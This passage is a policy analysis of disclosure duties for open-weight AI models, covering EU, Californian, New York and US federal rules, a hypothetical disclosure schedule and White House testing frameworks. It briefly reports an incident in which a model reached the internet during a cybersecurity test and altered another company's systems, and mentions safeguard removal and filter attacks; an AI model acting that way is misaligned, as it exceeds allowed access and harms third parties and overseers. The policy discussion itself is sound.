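A public body could run the vetting instead, under published criteria. The rules could require it to decide within a set time, give reasons for refusals and allow appeals. It could reserve some places for people with no ties to the developer and lend them computers, since permission to study a very large model is of little use without the means to run it. Researchers who get access should be free to publish criticism that contains no dangerous detail.

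People outside the vetted group will also find problems. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a 2024 letter asking for legal protection for such research. Open weights reduce this obstacle because anyone can test the model after release without asking permission. Vetting therefore matters most for access before release and for documents that never become public.

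### If small developers cannot cope

A university group with five engineers cannot assign a team to disclosure the way a large company can. But developers already produce much of the information for their own use. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also provide a three-page template.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that software fill in much of the documentation while the developer builds the system, including version numbers, test results and filter settings. That would save time, but a person would still have to decide which details are safe to publish. If the software put everything in one file, a small team could easily publish its filter settings by accident.

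Disclosure duties can also depend on the danger. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would apply its full requirements only to claims that affect decisions about deployment or governance. Exemptions from disclosure should likewise depend on what the model can do rather than the company's size, because a small team can make a powerful open-weight model more dangerous.

A government laboratory could run the most hazardous tests for small developers with capable models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants warned against having the same organization provide services to a developer and later audit it, so a different body would have to judge the results.

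### A disclosure schedule for an imaginary model

A hypothetical developer plans to publish the weights of Heron, a large model that is especially good at finding flaws in software. The developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and already offers Heron to customers online. An independent auditor works under rules like those above.

The schedule gives government testers 45 days before release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model came out, so 45 days should allow about three weeks for testing and another three weeks to act on the results.

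| Item | Recipient | Time | Level of detail | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly final weights | Government testers | 45 days before release | Complete copy on isolated computers | Testers can run any test they need while the results can still affect the release |
| Release decision | Government, then the public | 14 days before; at release | Who approved it, on what evidence, and whom to contact about flaws | Someone has to answer for the decision |
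| Capability scores, with safeguards intact and removed | Government and auditor, then the public | 45 days before; at release | Scores, margins of error and test conditions | Defenders learn the real danger, and attackers could run the tests anyway |
| Dangerous test questions and expert answers | Auditor | 45 days before | Full set, read on the developer's premises; the public gets a redacted example at release | The answers could help an attacker even without Heron |
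| Summary of training data and filtering | Public | At release | Sources, languages, subjects filtered, share removed, and scores with and without filtering | Researchers can judge the filter, and attackers learn very little |
| Exact filtering rules | Auditor, then vetted researchers | 45 days before; after the developer replaces the filter | Full rules, with no copies | The rules could help someone poison the next model |
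| Documents that the filter removed | Auditor | 45 days before | Random sample, read on the developer's premises | The auditor can check for mistakes without spreading the material |
| General red-team findings | Downstream developers, then the public | 14 days before; at release | Types of failure, how often they happen and what helps | Companies can prepare their products |
| Working attacks on filters around hosted copies | Hosting companies and the filter's maker | As soon as testers find them | Full prompts; the public gets a general description after a fix or 90 days | These companies can block the attacks |
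| Flaws that Heron finds in other software | The software's makers | As soon as Heron finds them | Full technical report; the public gets a notice after a fix or 90 days | The makers can fix the flaws for everyone |
| Misuse of the online service | Government and hosting companies, then the public | 14 days before; every three months afterwards | Types and numbers of cases, without customers' names | It suggests what people will try with downloaded copies |

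If Heron finds a serious browser flaw 20 days before release, the browser's maker may still be working on a fix when the weights come out, and anyone could then use Heron to find the same flaw. The developer should decide in advance which unfixed flaws would delay the release, because it will be under pressure to launch by the time one turns up.

The developer might also change Heron after the government has tested it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends repeating the affected tests after any important change to the data, training or design. If the developer retrained Heron ten days before release, it would have to postpone the release or publish a model that nobody had properly tested. The schedule gives officials time to object, but only a law could give them the power to stop the release.

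Restricted items need regular review, perhaps every six months. If someone else has already published an attack, keeping it secret protects nobody, and the developer should tell the public how to defend against it. If newer models can use a withheld detail to do more harm, the auditor may need to recommend tighter access.

A shorter schedule would be enough for a much weaker model from a small developer. It could cover only the release decision, the capability scores, the summary of data and filtering, and the general red-team findings, all of which the developer could publish on the day of release.

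## Requiring disclosure by law

Developers can ignore a schedule like Heron's unless a law makes them follow it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI developers to disclose information, and members of Congress have proposed national ones. An official comparing these laws should look at which developers they cover, what those developers must disclose and to whom, what they may withhold for security, and how the laws treat open models.

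### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with one billion parameters, so nearly all well-known open-weight models qualify. The Act applies to any model offered for download in the EU, wherever its developer is based.

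The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the main duties. Developers must:

1. Write technical documentation that covers how they trained and tested the model and the results of their evaluations, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
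3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content they used for training.

This is a form of tiered disclosure. The AI Office can see the full documentation in private, so the Act has less need for rules about what developers may redact. Article 78 instead limits officials to requesting only the data they strictly need, and requires them to protect it and delete it when they no longer need it.

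The first two duties do not apply to free and open-source models. For a model to qualify, its developer must let anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. The Commission also requires the developer not to charge for it. Publishing weights is therefore not always enough. Meta's Llama licenses, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which is hard to reconcile with these conditions.

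Developers that qualify for the exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The European Commission designed its template for the summary to be broad rather than technically detailed. Developers list their main datasets and describe the other sources in prose, mostly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. An official could learn from the summary that a model was trained on scientific papers, but probably not whether the developer removed the ones about dangerous viruses.

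A developer loses the exemption if its model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is as capable as the most advanced ones. The developer must then meet all four duties and must also test the model against attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

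The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. This helps with open models because the notice can arrive during training, which gives officials time to request the documentation before anyone can download the weights.

Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by persuading the Commission that another method works as well. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, as PPC Land reported. It must still comply with the Act and persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate.

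People who modify someone else's model rarely acquire these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they count as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does this and uploads the result will not have to give the AI Office any documentation.

### How the EU has enforced it so far

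The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and in serious cases ask for a model's withdrawal or recall. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

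The power to recall a model is much less useful for open weights than for a hosted service. The AI Office's power to demand documents and test a model matters more, provided the office uses it before release.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which Osborne Clarke (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, and the amended Article 53 still contains the open-source exemption.

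The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores the first request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

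The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. An open-weight developer can answer the last question only for its own online service.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), so the public cannot tell whether Moonshot or DeepSeek received a request or replied to one. A reply, or the lack of one, would be the best early evidence of whether the Act can get information from Chinese developers.

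Staffing may also limit what the AI Office can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly one person for each company that received a request, and properly testing a single large model can take a team weeks.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers far fewer models. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the one the EU uses for systemic risk.

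Anyone who releases a frontier model must publish a short transparency report. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. An official could find most of this, apart from the contact details, on the model's download page.

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting their affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For each new frontier model, these developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from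 using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is sensible because investigators can later check what the developer hid. But it does not require anyone independent to read the redacted parts when the documents are published, so a developer could conceal weak tests for years.

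SB 53's disclosure duties have no exemption for open models. The law defines release to include letting others modify or copy the model, so publishing weights counts as release. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they protect "unreleased" weights, wording that allows for publishing the weights later.

The definition of catastrophic risk also contains a version of the marginal risk test. It excludes information that a model gives if people can find much the same information publicly in a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore defend a dangerous answer by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's open model that gives the same answer. This avoids the problem of many developers each adding a little risk and using one another as an excuse.

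SB 53 lets developers publish their reports when they release a model. This is a serious weakness for open models, because officials cannot act on a report before the weights are public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state amended it to resemble California's law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is also $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). Under the EU's rules, a company with worldwide turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of €3 billion.

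New York's law differs from California's in some important ways. It requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their framework, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The redaction rules are similar to California's, and PolicyRisk notes that developers must keep the full records for five years.

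The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes. This gives the state more leverage than a fine would, because a developer that refuses to file cannot legally release its model there.

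But that leverage applies only to the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on other people's models are not covered. If an American cloud company offers a Chinese open-weight model to hospitals in New York, it does not have to provide a transparency report. The hospitals will get one only if the original developer is covered and complies.

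Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but it may come too late for a particular model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and its successor in November, so both could easily have come out between yearly audits.

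### Which open-weight developers are covered?

The thresholds depend on how much computing a developer used for training, which many developers don't publish. A common rule of thumb gives an estimate. Training takes about six operations for each parameter the model uses and each token it reads, so

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those "active" parameters count. The estimates below use developers' published figures for models from 2024 and 2025.

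| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with the states' 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6% |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 44% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
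| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 3% |

All five models exceed the EU's general threshold of 10^23. Only Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and none comes close to the threshold in California and New York.

Newer models have probably used more computing. If a developer tripled both the active parameters and the training tokens of DeepSeek-V3, the training computation would rise ninefold, to 3 × 10^25 operations. That is well above the EU's threshold but less than a third of the states'. Some of the strongest Chinese models of 2026 may therefore count as having systemic risk under EU law but fall outside SB 53. These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Developers now use much more computing for it than they once did.

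Officials can count the active parameters in a downloaded model but not the tokens it was trained on, so they cannot tell from the weights alone whether training used enough computing power for the law to apply. A developer just below the threshold has little reason to disclose its total voluntarily. The simplest fix would be to require every developer of a large model to disclose how much computing power it used for training, since this number is almost no use to attackers.

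The revenue threshold excludes still more developers. Amazon, Meta, Google, Nvidia, Alibaba and OpenAI all take in far more than $500 million a year, but the nonprofit Ai2 and younger companies such as Z.ai took in less in the years covered by their published accounts. A company must also have trained a frontier model to count as a large frontier developer.

Even then, the reporting duty applies only to its frontier models. OpenAI very likely qualifies because of its closed models. But it reported that training the larger version of gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. That is too little computation for SB 53 to require a transparency report for the model.

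These thresholds also fit badly with the advice California received from Bommasani and colleagues, who listed DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. R1, a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, used only a few percent of the computing power a model needs to count as "frontier" under SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommended that governments be ready to change what the thresholds measure as well as where they are set.

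The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies or models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. The EU's power to designate a model by its capabilities suits open models better, because a developer can build on others' work and reach a dangerous level of capability with much less computing.

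### Federal duties, past and proposed

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to make developers of models above that threshold report to the federal government. The reports, which went to officials and not to the public, had to describe the developers' training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models did in red-team tests.

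The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This allowed for the possibility that a small specialized model could be dangerous, which SB 53's single threshold does not do.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. A president can quickly impose such a duty or remove a predecessor's, so a lasting disclosure requirement needs a statute.

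Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set disclosure rules for the largest models, in consultation with NIST and other agencies. Developers would have to publish information about their training data, how they manage it, the model's purposes and the computing power they used.

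According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*, companies would also describe their models' precautions on subjects such as elections, health care and biological weapons. Small and new companies would get official guidance, help from a technical adviser and a three-month grace period. The FTC would warn any company at least two weeks before taking action against it.

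The bill exempts "fully open-source" models. If this means models whose developers publish their weights, training data and pipeline, the exemption would cover OLMo and Apertus but not Kimi or DeepSeek. It would then be much narrower than the EU's exemption and easier to defend. If the FTC instead treated any model with downloadable weights as open source, developers of most models that concern officials could avoid the rules. Congress should define the term in the bill.

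Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, told Bloomberg Government that companies might distrust an agency that faces accusations of politicization. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, thought the bill was more about creating new grounds for lawsuits than about transparency.

In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At the maximum rate, four days of fines for one violation would total $1 million, the most that New York can impose for a first violation. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first, so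 their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | H.R. 8094 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Models above about 10^23 operations, with more duties above 10^25 | Models above 10^26, with more duties for developers over $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as California | The largest models, as defined by the FTC |
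| **What they disclose** | Training, testing and evaluation results; summary of training content | Basic facts; large developers add a risk framework and assessment summaries | Similar, with a more detailed framework and a registration statement | Training data, purposes, computing and precautions |
| **Who receives it** | AI Office, companies building on the model, public | Mostly the public; some reports go to the state | Public and a state office | Public |
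| **What they may withhold** | Full documentation stays with the AI Office; trade secrets have protection | Trade secrets and security details, with reasons | Sensitive details, with reasons | For the FTC to settle; sponsors do not want companies to reveal their algorithms |
| **Open models** | Partly exempt unless they have systemic risk | No exemption | No special exemption in the thresholds | "Fully open-source" models exempt |

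### Should open models be exempt?

The EU's main reasons for its exemption are that open models support research and innovation, and that their openness already provides transparency. The second reason is partly true, because outsiders can measure an open model's abilities, and a developer that wants the exemption has to publish the architecture, which many closed developers keep secret. Closed developers can satisfy the first EU duty by writing documents that the public never sees.

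The cost argument is strongest for developers that earn nothing from a model. A university that gives one away has no sales revenue to pay for compliance staff. If the rules cost too much, it may decide not to publish the weights. Researchers would then lose access to the model, and the government would learn nothing more about it.

In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) argues that the EU's exemptions are too narrow to help much and discourage people from maintaining open-source projects in Europe. She also objects that the Act does not define open-source AI precisely, which encourages companies to build "openish" systems that are just open enough to qualify for the benefits.

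The exemption removes the duties that matter most for open models. Article 53 requires other developers to document a model's training, testing and evaluation results, much of which officials cannot get from the weights.

The exemption also reduces scrutiny of models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. Nobel and colleagues criticize the EU Act for treating openness too simply. A component-by-component rule would solve much of this problem. Developers would have to document only the components they had not published in usable form.

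A fully open developer could answer a question about training data by linking to the data, while an open-weight developer would have to write a summary. Both would have to describe their tests and explain why they decided to release the model, since publishing data and code does not provide that information. For a small model, a few pages would be enough.

Some duties, though, are impossible for open developers to meet, not just expensive. Nobel and colleagues point to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required certifications about monitoring and safeguards after release, which developers cannot guarantee once strangers have the weights. Exempting open developers from such a duty makes sense, because imposing it would in effect ban open weights. But any developer can meet a duty to report what it knew and did before release.

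### Compelled speech

In the United States, a developer could challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most tolerant of laws that make a business state plain facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to say in certain advertisements that clients who lost might owe costs. Under that precedent, the required statement must be factual, uncontroversial, and not unduly burdensome.

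Laws that make companies give opinions are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. The companies could describe their policies in their own words, but the court thought the law still made them take positions on controversial subjects.

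Keeping the reports private may not solve the problem. The same court found in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) that California probably could not require online companies to write assessments of how their services might harm children, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential.

Under these rulings, a duty to report test scores, the amount of data filtered or the computing power used for training looks fairly safe from legal challenge. A duty to explain what counts as a catastrophic risk looks more vulnerable. SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds, but the companies in *X Corp.* also had that freedom. California could reply that a risk assessment concerns the safety of the company's own product, and a court might well accept that argument.

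Musk's company xAI has already challenged a related law in court. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, California has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data since January 2026. In *xAI v. Bonta*, the company argued that this requirement compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

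A law that forbids release until the developer has filed a disclosure may also raise a First Amendment question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. If weights are speech, New York's registration rule could look like a license to publish. Courts usually expect licensing systems for speech to have clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. Legislators can easily include these, and a duty to file 45 days before release would be easier to defend if the law also let the developer go ahead when the government does not respond.

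### Copyright and training data

Developers often withhold details of their training data mainly for reasons other than security. Authors and publishers can use a list of sources as evidence for a lawsuit, though an attacker would gain little from it. Slaughter and May, a law firm, observes that developers have become more reluctant to disclose their data as competition has grown, while copyright holders have pressed for more detail.

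In February 2023, Meta named Books3 in the paper on its first Llama model. Books3 was a collection of nearly 200,000 books, including many pirated copies. That July, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta and cited the paper in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2 came out the same month and said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Meta must have written most of it before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit probably did not cause the change. But other developers could see that naming a dataset might get them sued.

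In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million works, to settle a case over pirated books. A company facing that kind of claim might prefer to pay New York's maximum fine for a first violation, which is less than a thousandth as much, rather than disclose. The risk of such claims may help explain why, as Euractiv reports, many developers have published thin training summaries or none at all.

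A government that wants safety information should ask for it separately from copyright information. If one form covers both copyrighted sources and the removal of hazardous biology data, a developer's lawyers will want to keep the whole form vague. A separate form for hazard filtering would let the developer say which subjects it filtered and how much it removed without identifying its copyrighted sources.

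Officials could also receive the full list of sources in private, and the law could bar private plaintiffs from using that copy in court. Authors would reasonably object if this were the only disclosure, because they would have no way to learn whether a developer had used their work. A public summary that names the main collections would help them begin to find out. SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets and security but does not list fear of lawsuits as a reason, and other laws should state explicitly that it is not a valid one.

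The EU may soon require developers to disclose more. The Commission is reviewing whether copyright holders have enough access to information about training data and might propose legislation in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). The European Parliament has also called for more transparency, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledged in its reply.

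Fully open developers have the most to lose if legislators ignore this problem, because anyone can search their published data for a copyrighted book. Critics of a company that releases only the weights have to guess what is in its training data. If new rules increase the risk of lawsuits without protecting developers that publish their data, some of those developers may release only the weights next time.

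## Encouraging disclosure without a mandate

The United States has no national law that makes AI developers disclose how they build and test their models, and state laws do not cover many developers of open-weight models. Officials can still offer developers something in return for information, for example expert testing, protection from lawsuits, government contracts or grants. Such an offer works only if its value to the developer outweighs the delay, cost and exposure of accepting it. Developers can also set standards for themselves.

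### Thirty days of early access

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models before release, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers of advanced models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. It also provides for working with companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and fix software flaws, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

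Officials showed the resulting framework to a group of companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, few employees could use the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to the version they planned to release. That is sensible, because testing an early version may reveal little about the final one.

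In return, developers get confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property, according to the consultant Alex Goryachev in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). They also get tests they could not run themselves, because the government's benchmarks for cyber abilities are secret. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* said some companies mainly want to stay in the government's "good graces".

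A developer might decline because a month's wait could make it miss a launch date, because it fears a leak, or because it does not know what it would be agreeing to. Companies that the White House did not invite could not read the framework. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' concern that Washington was quietly deciding who gets a head start. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would have a civilian agency oversee advanced AI publicly.

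Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told the Daily Signal there is "no good reason to hide how the program works" (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). On September 9, a coalition asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

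Chilson is right to separate the test questions from the terms of participation. Publishing the eligibility rules, deadlines and protections for developers might lead more companies to take part, and it would not help attackers or let developers train for the test, as publishing the questions could.

### How open models came to be exempt

The exemption followed a month of argument about Chinese models. In July, reports suggested that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction the Chinese labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

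More than 200 companies and organizations responded on July 24 with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral and Hugging Face were among them. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

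They asked the government for four main things:

- more computing power for startups and researchers
- investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks
- no premature restrictions on open models
- a distinction between the theft of closed models' abilities and ordinary distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs

They did not offer to submit models for testing or to document how they trained them. They argued that open models allow a broad community to find flaws, which is true of flaws in the finished model but not of flaws in how its developer filtered the training data.

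Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But according to SiliconANGLE, he wanted safety testing for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if open competitors had to wait for tests. However, it would also have to submit its own models, which the government was already asking it to do by then.

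The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the debate suggested, since neither wanted a blanket ban. They differed over whether a powerful open model should undergo testing before release, and in August the White House left such models out of its AI risk review. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association was part of the reason (MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

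### Arguments over the exemption

One argument for the exemption is that the Chinese companies that make most of the leading open models would not join a voluntary program. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He is probably right, but that does not explain why the framework should leave out open models from Meta or Nvidia.

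Another argument is that open models keep a few closed companies from dominating the market. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed to fear this dominance more than Chinese competition. A delay would hurt an open-weight developer. By Raschka's figures, a 30-day wait would have put Kimi K3.1 Pro 94 days behind the best closed models at release, instead of 64. But the same wait would hurt closed developers too, and the government still asks them to accept it.

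Some people also think it is pointless to test safeguards that anyone can remove. MacCarthy replies that developers should install them anyway, and that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through distillation or further training. That comparison is weak, because the developer of a closed model can cut off customers who try this. It would be better for the government to test a copy of the model that it had already tampered with, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because the results would still be useful after someone removed the safeguards.

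MacCarthy's best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed the incident on August 5, about four weeks after making the model publicly available. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the framework, this would take the newer model out of the government's review, even though Meta could not recall it afterwards.

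MacCarthy would go further and ban open models that fail their tests. The reporter Tony Peng objects that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy answers that people usually get models through services the US can regulate, such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and that bans on guns and pirated material do some good even when enforcement is imperfect.

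A ban would probably reduce casual misuse, but it would do much less against a determined group with its own computers, which is the greater worry with weapons. Early testing is valuable even without a ban. If officials learn three weeks before release that an open model can attack hospital software, they can use those weeks to warn the hospitals.

The exemption might also help Chinese developers, the ones Washington worries about most. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that it could give China's open-source companies a "boost". MacCarthy thinks the US would have more leverage in safety talks with China if all models had to be tested to gain access to the American market.

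The arguments for exempting open models are stronger against restrictions than against testing. According to Mitchell, officials told industry at the August 4 meeting that they were considering an extension to open models. They could start with a voluntary program that leaves the release decision to the developer. The government would tamper with a copy of the model, as a well-funded attacker might, and give the developer the results privately. A small company that cannot afford such tests would have a good reason to take part. Judging by CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, 30 days could be enough for a basic test, though tampering would take longer.

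### What the September accord changed

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to police themselves. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering giving the terms legal force.

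The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced these:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
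| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that none of their dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish. The list also includes no promise to publish the auditors' findings, so the government could learn that a company has hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

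Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI all release open-weight models. The promises apply to whole companies, so Nvidia's auditor could examine a Nemotron model before Nvidia publishes it. But the White House statement, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, does not mention open models. It describes controls that ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company can apply such controls to models on its own computers, but not to copies that other people have downloaded.

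The December announcement therefore leaves the August exemption in place. What Meta and Nvidia ask their auditors to do will determine whether anyone outside each company examines its open models before release. Officials could ask all six companies to say publicly whether the audit covers open-weight releases, whether it includes tampering tests, and whether the auditor must finish before the company releases the weights. Publishing these answers would not help attackers. The accord would still not cover Amazon, which released Ergo, or any of the Chinese developers.

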